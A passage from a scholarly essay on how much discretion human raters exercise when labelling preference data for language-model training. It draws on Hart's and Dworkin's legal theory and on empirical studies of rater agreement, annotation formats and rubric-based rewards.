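The last two doubts come from the words "drug" and "official health guidance", which the short rule did not contain. The developer could define those as well, for instance by counting any sentence that names a drug and a dose as a recommendation. That definition would be easy to apply, but it would stop the model from reading the back of an ibuprofen packet to a blind user. Hart warned that a rigid definition settles future cases before anyone knows what they are, and that it will produce some results the rule's author would never have wanted.

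A general instruction for doubtful cases, such as "if unsure, prefer the more cautious response", must itself be interpreted, as Hart said of rules of interpretation. In the baby's case, a rater could judge refusing more cautious because it may limit the developer's liability, or answering more cautious because it may protect the baby.

Detailed rules can still help. The longer version would probably get more raters to choose the right answer for the father, and a ban on instructions for making nerve gas might have almost no borderline cases. Social media companies have tested this approach much further in their rulebooks for content moderators.

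### "Principles Do Not Apply Themselves"

Razeghi (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, drawing on hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, which began with scripture and classical texts. According to this tradition, and especially the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, people bring their own expectations to a text and work out what it requires partly by considering the case in front of them, rather than understanding it completely before they apply it.

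Razeghi calls each choice between two outputs a "miniature hermeneutic event". The rater interprets the user's request, works out which principles bear on it, decides which has priority if they conflict and picks an answer, but only the pick enters the data. If a rater picks the answer that sends the father to a doctor, the label doesn't record whether the rater put helpfulness first, thought the rule made an exception for emergencies or forgot about the rule. For Razeghi, listing more principles can't remove the need for interpretation, because someone still has to decide which takes precedence and what to do when none clearly applies.

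This adds less to Hart and Dworkin than the new vocabulary suggests, but one distinction is useful. Buyl and colleagues found that raters sometimes choose against an answer that all the relevant principles support. They treat this as an arbitrary use of discretion, while Razeghi would rather call it misreading or ignoring the text. That seems right for many such cases. A rater who overlooks a clear rule has made a mistake rather than filled a gap, so disagreement between raters is by itself poor evidence that guidelines leave something open.

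Razeghi goes too far in claiming that, because conflicts and gaps are frequent, raters "hold the real decision-making power". Razeghi has no new data on their frequency and relies on counts by Buyl and colleagues. Even if conflicts and gaps are frequent, the developer can still choose the prompts, discard labels and rewrite the principles.

Razeghi proposes that developers record why raters put one principle above another and treat those records somewhat like precedents, since courts accept discretion when judges give reasons that others can review.

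Reviewing the raters' choices would still not show how the finished model applies a principle, because the model writes its own responses while a dataset contains fixed ones. Razeghi puts a limit on how far the two can diverge. Let each response have a loss between 0 and L, where a higher loss means a worse response. Let TV be the total variation distance between the model's responses and the dataset's, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses. Then

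|average loss of the model − average loss in the dataset| ≤ 2 × L × TV

Suppose a medical dataset contains only direct answers and refusals. The model asks a follow-up question 30% of the time and otherwise responds as the dataset does, so TV is 0.3. If a bad response has a loss of 1 and any other response has a loss of 0, the formula allows the model's rate of bad responses to differ from the dataset's by up to 60 percentage points. Losses are never negative, so the real maximum is L × TV, or 30 points. That is still a large difference, and it would come entirely from follow-up questions that no rater had judged.

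### Discretion on someone else's behalf

Suppose guidelines leave some comparisons open, raters decide them, and some of those decisions affect the model. A supporter of the strong constituent view would conclude that raters share in governing the model and have a claim to be represented.

Ordinary working life suggests that people can use their own judgment on someone else's behalf without becoming principals themselves. Suppose a house seller authorizes an estate agent to accept a good offer from a reliable buyer. One buyer offers £400,000 in cash, and another offers £410,000 but has to sell a flat first. The agent has to weigh £10,000 against the risk that the sale falls through, and the seller hasn't said how. The agent's choice may determine who lives in the house for the next thirty years, but nobody would conclude that the agent owns part of the house or has become a second principal.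 The agent decides on behalf of the seller, who can change the instructions or find another agent. Employees are often in the same position. Dworkin's sergeant, for example, works for the lieutenant whether the order is to take the five most experienced men or any five.

Comparing raters to an agent supports only part of the instrument view, the claim that the developer can remain the single principal however much discretion raters have. It conflicts with the claim that raters merely apply the developer's judgment, because an agent with discretion uses their own judgment. Supporters of the instrument view tend to treat these as one claim.

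In arrangements like InstructGPT's chat room, raters could refer hard cases to the people who wrote the rules, but referral can cover only a small share of cases. Suppose 40 raters each judge 100 comparisons a day and the guidelines don't settle one in ten. Answering the resulting 400 questions at five minutes each would take more than 33 hours, or the full working day of at least four researchers. Developers hire raters largely to avoid spending that time.

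Raters also ask only about cases that they notice are hard. One rater may think a pill reminder is obviously harmless, while another thinks it is obviously medical advice. Neither will ask, so the developer will receive contradictory labels from two confident raters. When the developer does answer a question, raters still have to decide how far the answer extends. If the developer approves pill reminders, a rater will soon have to decide whether that approval covers a response that tells a user what to do about a missed dose.

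As Hart's remark about unsettled aims suggests, a developer that has never thought about reminders has no opinion for a rater to apply. If someone asks, the developer forms an opinion and makes the decision itself, much as OpenAI's researchers came to agree on many summaries only after discussing them. If nobody asks, the rater decides without applying the developer's judgment, but may still be acting for the developer. In the same way, the house seller's agent was working for the seller even if the seller had no opinion about buyers with flats to sell.

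The comparison with an agent is imperfect because raters' decisions are harder to check. An estate agent can explain a decision, and the seller can see the price. Judges publish their reasons, and higher courts correct their decisions over time. Buyl and colleagues point out that raters' decisions have no such built-in review, and that a model can repeat them across millions of conversations. A developer that receives only a label may not know that the rater used any discretion. The developer has then lost some control over its model, but the rater hasn't gained a right to that control, just as an estate agent doesn't gain a share in a house when the owner fails to read the paperwork.

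Some raters may not be exercising discretion in Hart's sense. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to go by their own preference in borderline cases, which is closer to choosing between two drinks than to weighing what OpenAI would want. The raters' tastes can still affect the model, and that influence is more personal than an agent's judgment, but asking people for their preferences doesn't make them a company's constituents.

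Estate agents, jurors and members of parliament all have discretion, but they differ in whom they are supposed to serve and who may overrule them. To tell which of these raters resemble, one therefore has to look beyond their discretion to the terms on which the developer engaged them and what it does when it disagrees with their answers.

However long a developer's guidelines are, publishing them can't show that its model reflects only the developer's judgment, because raters inevitably decide some cases that the guidelines don't settle. How much this matters depends on how many labels rest on such decisions. The share could be one in a thousand or one in three, and reasoning about the nature of rules can't establish which.

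## Counting how often stated principles settle the answer

Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how often a list of 21 principles would have been enough on its own to choose between two responses in two public datasets of human comparisons.

### How the method works

A judge considers one principle at a time. For each pair of responses, the judge decides which one better follows "be helpful", then which better follows "avoid harm", and so on down the list. The judge can also answer "neither". These verdicts place the pair in one of three classes:

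- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response, and no principle favours the other.
- Conflict: some principles favour one response and some favour the other.
- Indifference: no principle favours either response.

Buyl and colleagues hold that the rater lacks discretion only when there is a consensus among the principles. When no principle favors one answer over another, the rater still has to choose, but the principles don't explain the choice.

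Suppose the list has three principles and a rater judges four pairs:

| Question and responses | Be helpful | Avoid harm | Refer to experts | Class | Rater's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure tablets: (A) double the dose, (B) ask your doctor | Neither | B | B | Consensus | B |
| Baby with a fever: (A) see a doctor tonight, (B) sorry, no medical advice | A | A | A | Consensus | B |
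| Mild headache: (A) take an aspirin, (B) see a doctor | A | Neither | B | Conflict | A |
| Name for a cat: (A) Felix, (B) Oscar | Neither | Neither | Neither | Indifference | B |

Arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs in which the rater chose the response that the principles opposed. This rater did so in one of the two pairs, the one about the baby, so the figure is 50%. Choosing by coin toss would also give about 50% in the long run.

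Supremacy shows which principle wins when two of them disagree:

supremacy of c over d = (pairs where the rater sided with c against d) / (pairs where c and d disagreed)

Here "be helpful" and "refer to experts" conflict only on the headache, and the rater sides with helpfulness, so helpfulness has a supremacy of 100%. One case is too few to conclude much from. If the rater sided with helpfulness in 73 of 100 such pairs, its supremacy would be 73%. Buyl and colleagues turn these figures into priority weights with Bradley and Terry's formula, using the weights of two principles in place of a reward model's scores for two responses. A supremacy of 73% corresponds to a gap of about 1 between the weights. With a longer list of principles, the method finds the weights that best fit all the conflicts together, much as chess ratings summarize games among many players.

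Discrepancy is roughly the share of pairs of principles that two judges rank in opposite orders. If the rater's order is helpfulness, harm, experts and a model's order is helpfulness, experts, harm, they disagree on one pair out of three, or 33%. Two random rankings would disagree on 50% of pairs on average.

All these figures depend on which principles are on the list. If the third principle were "do not give medical advice", it would favour the refusal in the baby's case and make that pair a conflict. The rater's arbitrariness would then fall from 50% to zero, even though the rater's choices were the same.

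### What the count found

Buyl and colleagues used 2,354 test comparisons from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Anthropic's 2022 project, and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from a group at Peking University. The principles were the 21 seed statements of Collective Constitutional AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged every pair against each principle, seeing the pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped the few cases in which the order affected its answer.

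The principles conflicted in about 15 to 20% of pairs. They left a larger share of choices open, because pairs where they favored neither response also need a decision. Each principle taken alone favored neither response more than half the time on both datasets.

On HH-RLHF, raters went against 28.9% of the consensuses. PKU-SafeRLHF has three separate labels, and the figures were 14.4% for overall preference, 20.0% for helpfulness and 14.0% for safety.

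When principles conflicted in the HH-RLHF dataset, raters' choices most often agreed with "reject conspiracy theories", "avoid racism and sexism" and "reject cruelty". "Be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" ranked near the bottom. No principle won or lost all its conflicts.

These priorities describe the dataset as a whole, because Buyl and colleagues treat all its raters as one. If one principle beats another 60% of the time, each rater may favor it about 60% of the time, or 60% of raters may always favor it. The difference matters for the constituent view because, in the second case, hiring different people could reverse the result.

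### Whether raters' priorities carry over to models

Buyl and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset, starting from two small open models, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used these reward models to train language models with RLHF, and compared everything with the raters' overall preferences:

| Judge | Against consensus, HH-RLHF | Against consensus, PKU-SafeRLHF | Discrepancy from raters, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy from raters, PKU-SafeRLHF |
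|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |

The reward models reproduced the raters' priorities fairly well. Twenty-one principles make 210 pairs, and on HH-RLHF the Llama-3 reward model reversed the raters' order in about 30 of them. After RLHF, the Llama-3 language model reversed about 150 of the pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward models were closer to the raters' overall preferences than the raters' own safety labels were, with discrepancies of 16% and 32% respectively.

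Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to transfer raters' discretion to a language model. The results from before RLHF suggest, more narrowly, that RLHF hardly changed whatever the test was measuring. Both models' priorities already differed greatly from the raters', and although all four discrepancies rose slightly after RLHF, none rose by more than its standard error. So the study gives no sign that RLHF distorts priorities that the model would otherwise have had right.

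The test may also have measured the wrong thing. Buyl and colleagues showed the language models two responses and asked which was better, whereas RLHF trains a model to write responses that score well. The training could have changed how the models write without changing how they judge. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflect* that models are better at spotting when their own response breaks a principle than at writing one that follows it. Llama-3 also went against the consensus on HH-RLHF two thirds of the time, more often than if it had chosen at random, so it is hard to know what priorities, if any, its answers express. Comparing the responses that each model writes before and after RLHF would be a better test of how much raters' priorities carry over to the models.

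### The raters never saw the principles

Buyl and colleagues liken current alignment practice to a kangaroo court, with arbitrary judgments and no accountability. But nobody had given the HH-RLHF raters these 21 principles, so they could not have been disobeying them. Anthropic published the dataset before Collective Constitutional AI existed and had left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" largely to the raters.

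Anthropic's raters were also answering a different question, which was which of two responses was more harmful. Suppose neither response is harmful but one is more useful. "Be helpful" may then be the only principle that favours either response, which is enough to create a consensus for the more useful one. If a rater saw no difference in harm and favoured the less useful one, that choice would count as arbitrary even though the rater had done the task properly.

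Raters generally had to choose even when they saw no difference between the responses. The language models could answer that neither was better, and Buyl and colleagues left those pairs out of their scores. This makes the models look more principled than the raters. Coyne notes that Anthropic banned only a few people for very poor work, so some of the raters' choices were surely careless too.

The 21 statements are an odd set of rules in any case. Under one, the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and under another it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The public can sensibly vote on both, but no rater could follow both, so some of the measured conflict comes from the choice of list. A developer could have avoided that contradiction by picking a side, but not all contradictions are so easy to avoid. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation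 for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) finds that even after developers had filtered the public's proposals, the instruction to be as helpful as possible still often clashed with safety rules.

Buyl and colleagues tested PKU-SafeRLHF's labels only against the 21 principles, but the dataset's own rating rules would have been a better standard. Under those rules, a response that is harmless in all 19 categories of harm must rank as safer than one that isn't. This settles every pair with one harmless response and one harmful one. Counting the remaining pairs, in which both responses are harmless or both are harmful, would have shown how much the rule left to the raters' judgment.

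### The judge has discretion too

The definitions assume an oracle that judges every principle perfectly. Buyl and colleagues use GPT-4o in its place, and acknowledge that judging even one principle, such as "reject cruelty", can take discretion. They also point out that GPT-4o itself went against fewer than 1% of the consensuses because it was agreeing with its own verdicts.

In one of their published examples, a single doubtful verdict kept a pair of responses from being a consensus. A user remarks that some people will always be rich and others poor. One response distinguishes unequal wealth from unequal opportunity, and GPT-4o judged that five principles favoured it, including "value human equality". The other questions whether a hierarchy of classes is really natural, and GPT-4o judged that it better followed "avoid professional advice", though neither response gives any professional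 advice in the ordinary sense.

With 21 principles, even a low error rate can produce many false conflicts. If the judge wrongly favoured the opposing response on 1% of principles, and its errors were independent, 19% of true consensuses (1 − 0.99^21) would be recorded as conflicts. That is about as much conflict as the study found. Nobody has measured GPT-4o's error rate on this task, so the true amount of conflict could be well below 15%. It could also be higher, if GPT-4o often answered "neither" when a principle did apply.

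Other work suggests that verdicts on single principles are unstable. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had models extract principles from preference data and then apply them. When two models both judged that a principle applied, their verdicts on which response it favoured matched about 73% of the time. When a single model repeated the task, its verdicts matched about 81% of the time.

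By that standard, the raters don't seem to go against the principles unusually often. If a consensus rests on one principle, a second model might reverse GPT-4o's verdict about 27% of the time, and raters on HH-RLHF went against 28.9% of consensuses. The comparison is rough because many of the extracted principles were vague, and a consensus of several principles should be more stable than a single verdict. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against only 9.3% of the HH-RLHF consensuses when Buyl and colleagues simply asked it for the better response, although it could pass on unclear pairs.

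Clifford and colleagues also found that verdicts on individual principles don't reliably determine the overall decision. A model that saw the whole list and picked a winner agreed with the majority of the individual verdicts 73% of the time. Rewriting the principles for clarity raised agreement to 78%.

He et al. adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and had five open models judge whether responses complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half the cases. Small individual differences can produce a rate like this, since five judges who each independently departed from the usual answer 13% of the time would produce a dissent in half the cases. But for a few rules, such as one about desiring only humanity's benefit, at least one model dissented in over 85% of cases. On the five most disputed rules, telling the models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly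 or broadly, usually made them agree more.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use the guidelines a developer actually gave its raters, including the worked examples and any rules about priority. It would also use pairs of responses drawn at random from the training data, since hand-picked dilemmas would exaggerate the gaps in the guidelines. Several of the people who wrote the guidelines would judge each pair separately, and could answer that the guidelines don't settle it. If they disagreed, the pair would count as unsettled. A rater's different answer would count as a mistake only if the writers agreed on which response was better.

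Raters would need the same option to call a pair unsettled, and they would have to judge some pairs twice. Otherwise a slip would look the same as a considered judgment. Mistaking one for the other could change the results considerably. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

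Letting models judge in place of the guidelines' authors would be much cheaper, but models can agree with one another even where a rule leaves the answer open. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Everyone agreed where the official regulations prescribed the marking. Where the regulations were silent, two examiners adopted one coherent reading and the third adopted another. The models overwhelmingly matched the majority's reading, and none reproduced the third examiner's. Anyone who had asked only the models would have thought that the regulations settled these cases too.

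No published study seems to have run the whole test on the guidelines behind a model's training data. Some have run parts of it, mostly with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public statement of how its models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used the real document but had models rather than people apply it. Three models judged whether each of 5,000 responses complied, and pairs of them agreed 68% to 77% of the time. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

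One dispute concerned a response that made up a simplified example of how a bank might assess loans. Claude 4 Sonnet passed it because it was plainly educational, while OpenAI's o3 failed it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. Zhang and colleagues attribute most such disputes to different interpretations rather than oversights. But they designed their scenarios to force hard trade-offs, so the Spec probably settles a larger share of ordinary requests.

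In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 participants from 19 countries ranked four responses to each of several prompts without being shown the Spec, and a model ranked the same responses according to it. The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time, and differed mostly on political speech, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. Since the participants hadn't been shown the rules, they agreed because they shared many of OpenAI's views, not because they were obeying. The disagreement that Buyl and colleagues found likewise can't be disobedience. OpenAI also calls the Spec "inherently underspecified" and says that the people who know its intended meaning could not check hundreds of thousands of rankings.

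OpenAI has also asked people directly for their priorities. After ranking the responses, participants scored six criteria from −10 to 10 by how much they wanted a response to avoid or meet each one, and they could add their own criteria. This design removes the need for a model to infer which principle lay behind a choice.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) comes closest to the right procedure. To check OpenAI's test of compliance with the Spec, people labelled sample responses as compliant or not, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of a model applying a short rubric for each prompt. Whenever the two differed, someone reviewed the case to find out whether the rubric, the model applying it or the human label was wrong. If the possible findings had also included that the Spec itself leaves the case open, this would have been almost exactly the test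 needed here. Guo and Wolfe don't report how often each kind of error occurred, and they used the labels to check an evaluation, not to train a model.

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a much smaller study of the advice that models give, reports the best result for written guidance. Two lay raters received the scoring rules and worked examples, passed a comprehension check, and scored 191 items on three scales. Their average scores agreed with the researchers' own scores, with kappas between 0.82 and 0.90. So guidelines can bring outsiders close to the judgment of the people who wrote them, at least with two raters and one narrow topic. A developer's guidelines cover far more topics, and the people who write them may not agree with one another.

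## How the annotation format widens or narrows raters' discretion

Raters who follow the same guidelines can have very different amounts of discretion, depending on the form their answers take. Raters who pick the better of two responses have to decide how much each quality counts, which they don't have to do if they only report whether a response names a drug.

### Who does the weighing

Suppose a user asks how a fixed-rate mortgage works. A rater gives a thorough response 4 out of 5 for accuracy and 2 for clarity, and a breezy response 3 for accuracy and 5 for clarity. If the developer gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and clarity a weight of 0.3, the breezy response wins:

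thorough: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4

breezy: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the thorough response wins by the same margin, 3.6 to 3.4. The responses tie when accuracy has a weight of 0.75. The developer can change which response wins by adjusting the weights after the raters have finished, without consulting them.

When raters score each attribute separately, the developer decides how much each one counts. If the developer asked only which response was better, the rater would have to weigh the attributes, probably without thinking about numbers, and the label wouldn't show how.

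The rater keeps some influence through the scores. If this rater had given the breezy response 4 for clarity instead of 5, its total at the original weights would have been 3.3, and the thorough response would have won. A rater who knows the weights can also pick a winner first and then choose scores that produce that result.

The common formats divide the work like this:

| Format | What the rater decides | What the developer decides |
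|---|---|---|
| Overall choice between two responses | What matters, how much it matters and which response wins | Which responses to compare |
| Ranking of several responses | The same, for every pair in the ranking | Which responses to compare |
| Single score | What matters, how much it matters and what a 4 means | How to turn scores into a training signal |
| Score for each attribute | How good the response is on each attribute | The attributes and their weights |
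| Yes or no for each rule | Whether the response breaks the rule | The rules and the penalty for breaking them |
| Checklist or rubric | Whether the response meets each item | The items and their points |

When a rater ranks several responses, as InstructGPT's raters did, that rater's priorities decide many pairs at once. But ranking also rules out circular answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which a rater may give when judging pairs separately.

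Even with long guidelines, raters must weigh the criteria themselves if the final question is broad. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes how 16 raters compared pairs of research reports. Their guidelines listed good and bad signs for each dimension of quality, but the final instruction was to choose the report that was better "taken as a whole". If one report had better evidence and the other was better organised, the rater had to decide which mattered more.

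An example from education shows how much the weights given to criteria can matter. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, had three readers mark 30 Korean essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points. The essays by language models beat the students' essays by 18.35 points on average, and 8.19 of those points came from two criteria, correct spelling and suitable register. The students did best, or tied for best, on both creativity criteria. Giving creativity more points would have narrowed the gap, but it would also have made the scores depend more on each reader's judgment, because the readers agreed only weakly about creativity.

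### Whether scores and choices give the same answer

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had raters score single responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, from 1 to 7, and separately compare pairs of responses, with the option of calling them equal. The researchers then checked whether the response with the higher score was also the one that raters chose. The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

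Most of the mismatches involve a tie rather than a direct contradiction. In 45% of the pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods picked opposite winners in 14.2%.

When Bansal and colleagues compared raters with one another, they counted half a match if only one of the two judgments was a tie. By that rule, scores and choices matched about 63% of the time. One rater's choices matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, so changing the format altered the answers roughly as much as changing the rater. The scores and choices for a pair may have come from different people, in which case differences between raters would explain part of the mismatch.

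The format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices between responses, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared these picks with a reference model's responses, the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the score-trained model's picks won 39.2%. When people scored the responses instead, the score-trained model's picks did slightly better.

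In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people use both formats. They took 720 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 data and recruited 33 students from a graduate computer science course. Each student scored responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same responses or reported no preference. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

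The students' choices matched their own scores 60% of the time and contradicted them 12% of the time, and the rest were ties. Two different students choosing between the same responses agreed 59% of the time. Some students may have changed their minds on a second look, but a label clearly depends on more than who gives it.

The students agreed about equally in both formats. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.38 when Dsouza and Kovatchev derived preferences from scores and 0.40 when students chose directly. But the strongest disagreements mostly fell on different pairs in the two formats, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer that removes contested items would therefore remove mostly different ones depending on the format.

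Experts judging paintings agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, including composition and brush technique, and compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on each dimension. The researchers turned both sets of judgments into rankings. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, the experts reached 0.697 with scores and 0.795 with comparisons. Comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers used equal numbers of judgments from each format.

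Disagreement among the students probably had a different source from disagreement among the experts. The experts judged one dimension at a time and shared professional criteria, so much of their disagreement may have come from what each meant by a 3 or a 4. Comparisons remove that problem. The students had to decide for themselves what quality was in either format.

Comparing two paintings can't show whether both are poor. Zhao and colleagues used the comparisons to rank the paintings and set the scale with paintings whose scores the experts agreed on.

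### Ties and "cannot say"

Raters often have no preference. They called 30.9% of pairs equal in Bansal and colleagues' comparisons, and about 20% in Dsouza and Kovatchev's. If a developer forces a choice, such raters must go by some trivial difference or pick at random, and the data records a preference either way. The project on research reports banned ties, had at least three raters judge each pair and relied on the majority to deal with ambiguity. That helps if most raters lean the same way, but if they all pick at random, the majority is random too.

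A rater who may answer "unsure" doesn't have to decide cases that the guidelines leave open. The option also gives raters some control over what the model learns about, because developers tend to discard these answers. Glaese and colleagues discarded the "unsure" answers of Sparrow's raters, and Bansal and colleagues dropped pairs of responses rated equal, because the usual training formula can't use them. If raters are mostly unsure about jokes about religion, for example, few such jokes will remain in the data.

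Developers can use ties instead of discarding them. Zhao and colleagues used Davidson's extension of the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats a tie as a third possible outcome. A tie can mean that the two responses are equally good, that the guidelines don't specify which is better, or that the rater doesn't know enough to judge. A developer could distinguish these cases by offering a separate answer for each.

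### One rule at a time

When Sparrow's raters judged a single rule, they did not have to decide how bad a breach was compared with a boring or inaccurate answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Glaese and colleagues found agreement of 0.53 for specific rules and 0.37 for a general rule, which leaves raters to work out what falls under it.

*RubricsTree* (2026) reports a larger gain in agreement with experts for an automated evaluator of health advice. The evaluator's kappa with a panel of six was 0.431 when it applied broad principles and 0.787 when it answered yes-or-no questions.

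Yes-or-no questions still leave room for disagreement. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, physicians mark whether a response meets each criterion in a set. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that 81.8% of the variation in these marks remained unexplained after accounting for the physician and the criterion. No physician marked the same case twice, so the figure does not separate careless slips from real differences in how physicians read a criterion in a particular case.

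Suppose a criterion for the earlier example of the feverish baby is "tells the father to have the baby seen tonight", and a response says, "Call a doctor if you're worried." One physician might mark the criterion as met because any father writing at 2 a.m. is worried. Another might mark it as unmet because the response leaves the decision to the father. The raters no longer have to decide how much urgency matters, but they still have to use judgment in borderline cases, as they would with any rule.

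### Rubrics and the people who write them

In 2025 and 2026, many researchers began to train models on rubrics, lists of criteria written for a single prompt or type of task. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the basic formula:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here s is the response's score on a criterion, often 1 if it meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight.

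A rubric for the baby's case might award 8 points for telling the father to have the baby seen tonight and 3 for listing warning signs, and deduct 6 for recommending a dose of medicine. A response that tells him to have the baby seen tonight but also suggests a dose of paracetamol gets 2 points, so it loses to a response that only lists warning signs, which gets 3. Most people choosing between the two would probably prefer the one that gets the baby to a doctor, but a rater marking the rubric's items can't express that preference. If the rubric's author had deducted 4 points for the dose instead of 6, the first response would have won, 4 to 3.

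A model usually applies the grading criteria during training, so people exercise much of their discretion when they write them. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*). Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. A physician who writes a criterion has more influence than a rater who compares two responses, because the criterion applies to every response any model gives to that prompt.

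*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases, and about 42% of the criteria appear in only one case. The physicians who write the criteria therefore have to make partly new rules for each case, as with Hart's "reasonable care".

Professional standards limit their freedom, however. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, checked the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional against authoritative guidelines, mostly using a model. The guidelines supported 881 (89%) of the 985 clinical criteria, contradicted 28, and did not address 67. For the other 9, they noted a lack of evidence or consensus. The remaining 150 criteria concerned matters such as formatting, which medical guidelines don't cover.

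Projects also divide the work of writing criteria. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), two clinicians set the scope and principles, seven wrote criteria, three checked the evidence and two settled disputes. The seven who wrote criteria therefore had less discretion than their role suggests, because they shared it with the people who set the scope and settled disputes.

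Some developers have models write the rubrics too. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 rubric items per prompt and labelled each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Whoever wrote the reference answers may have had more influence than anyone else. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that model graders were about as consistent with only the official answer (0.888) as with the full rubric (0.880).

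In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), model judges matched people's preferences more often when they used rubrics written by people than when they wrote their own. Across 1,147 pairs of responses, Gemini 3 Flash chose the response people preferred 58.0% of the time with its own rubrics and 85.3% of the time with rubrics written by people. Other judges improved by similar amounts. The researchers had picked pairs in which the worse response was likely to look better, for instance because it was longer, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary data.

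In one pair, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured a response that had assumed 3%. Two judges could each follow a different one of these rubrics perfectly and reach opposite verdicts.

For each prompt, two people independently drafted criteria, and a senior reviewer kept only those on which they agreed. This removed any differences in their priorities from the criteria before anyone marked a response, so a developer that measured only how well the markers agreed would not learn of them.

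Sharing a rubric can produce much of that agreement by itself. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), model judges' scores correlated at about 0.24 when each judge wrote its own rubric and at about 0.62 when they shared one.

The criteria people put in a rubric influence the trained model, at least to some extent. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on prompts that each had about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria. The number of its responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81.

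### What a list leaves out

A rater making an overall choice can take account of something that nobody thought to list. With a fixed list, such considerations have no effect unless the rater lets them influence the answers about listed items. Glaese and colleagues found at least 19 dialogues out of 566 (about 3%) with harms that none of Sparrow's rules covered. The developer learned of these harms because people could report harms outside the rules.

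Lists of criteria seem to miss much more in legal work. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising attorneys judged model-written answers to 30 legal tasks by scoring them against rubrics and by choosing between pairs. The researchers had created the answers at three levels of quality. The correlation with the intended quality order, where 1 is perfect, was 0.908 for the attorneys' choices and 0.150 for their rubric scores.

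The researchers chose the intended order themselves, and with only 30 tasks the result may depend on how good these rubrics were. Raters may also be able to make good comparisons without giving up rubrics. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, cites a study of US exams in which a model that was given the rubric and compared answers with each other did as well as one that scored them against the rubric.

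Chen and colleagues describe a proof that for any fixed list of criteria, some possible set of preferences exists that the list fails to predict at all. For example, if a list covers accuracy and length but users care only about kindness, the total score may be unrelated to what they want. The proof shows only that such preferences could exist, not that real users have them. It also assumes one fixed list, and writing new criteria for each prompt avoids that assumption.

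A checklist also can't help a rater choose between responses that all meet every item. In one RubricBench case, two answers about how much water to drink both met all the criteria. The model judge picked one because it fitted better with "healthy hydration practices", which the rubric didn't mention. A human rater who had to choose would also have needed a reason from outside the list, so even a detailed checklist can leave the rater to make an overall judgment.

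A developer could keep both formats, as DeepMind did for Sparrow, but would then have to decide what to do when they conflict. If raters often prefer responses that score badly on the rubric, the raters may be careless or the rubric may lack something they care about, and the scores alone can't show which.

### Written reasons and cited guidelines

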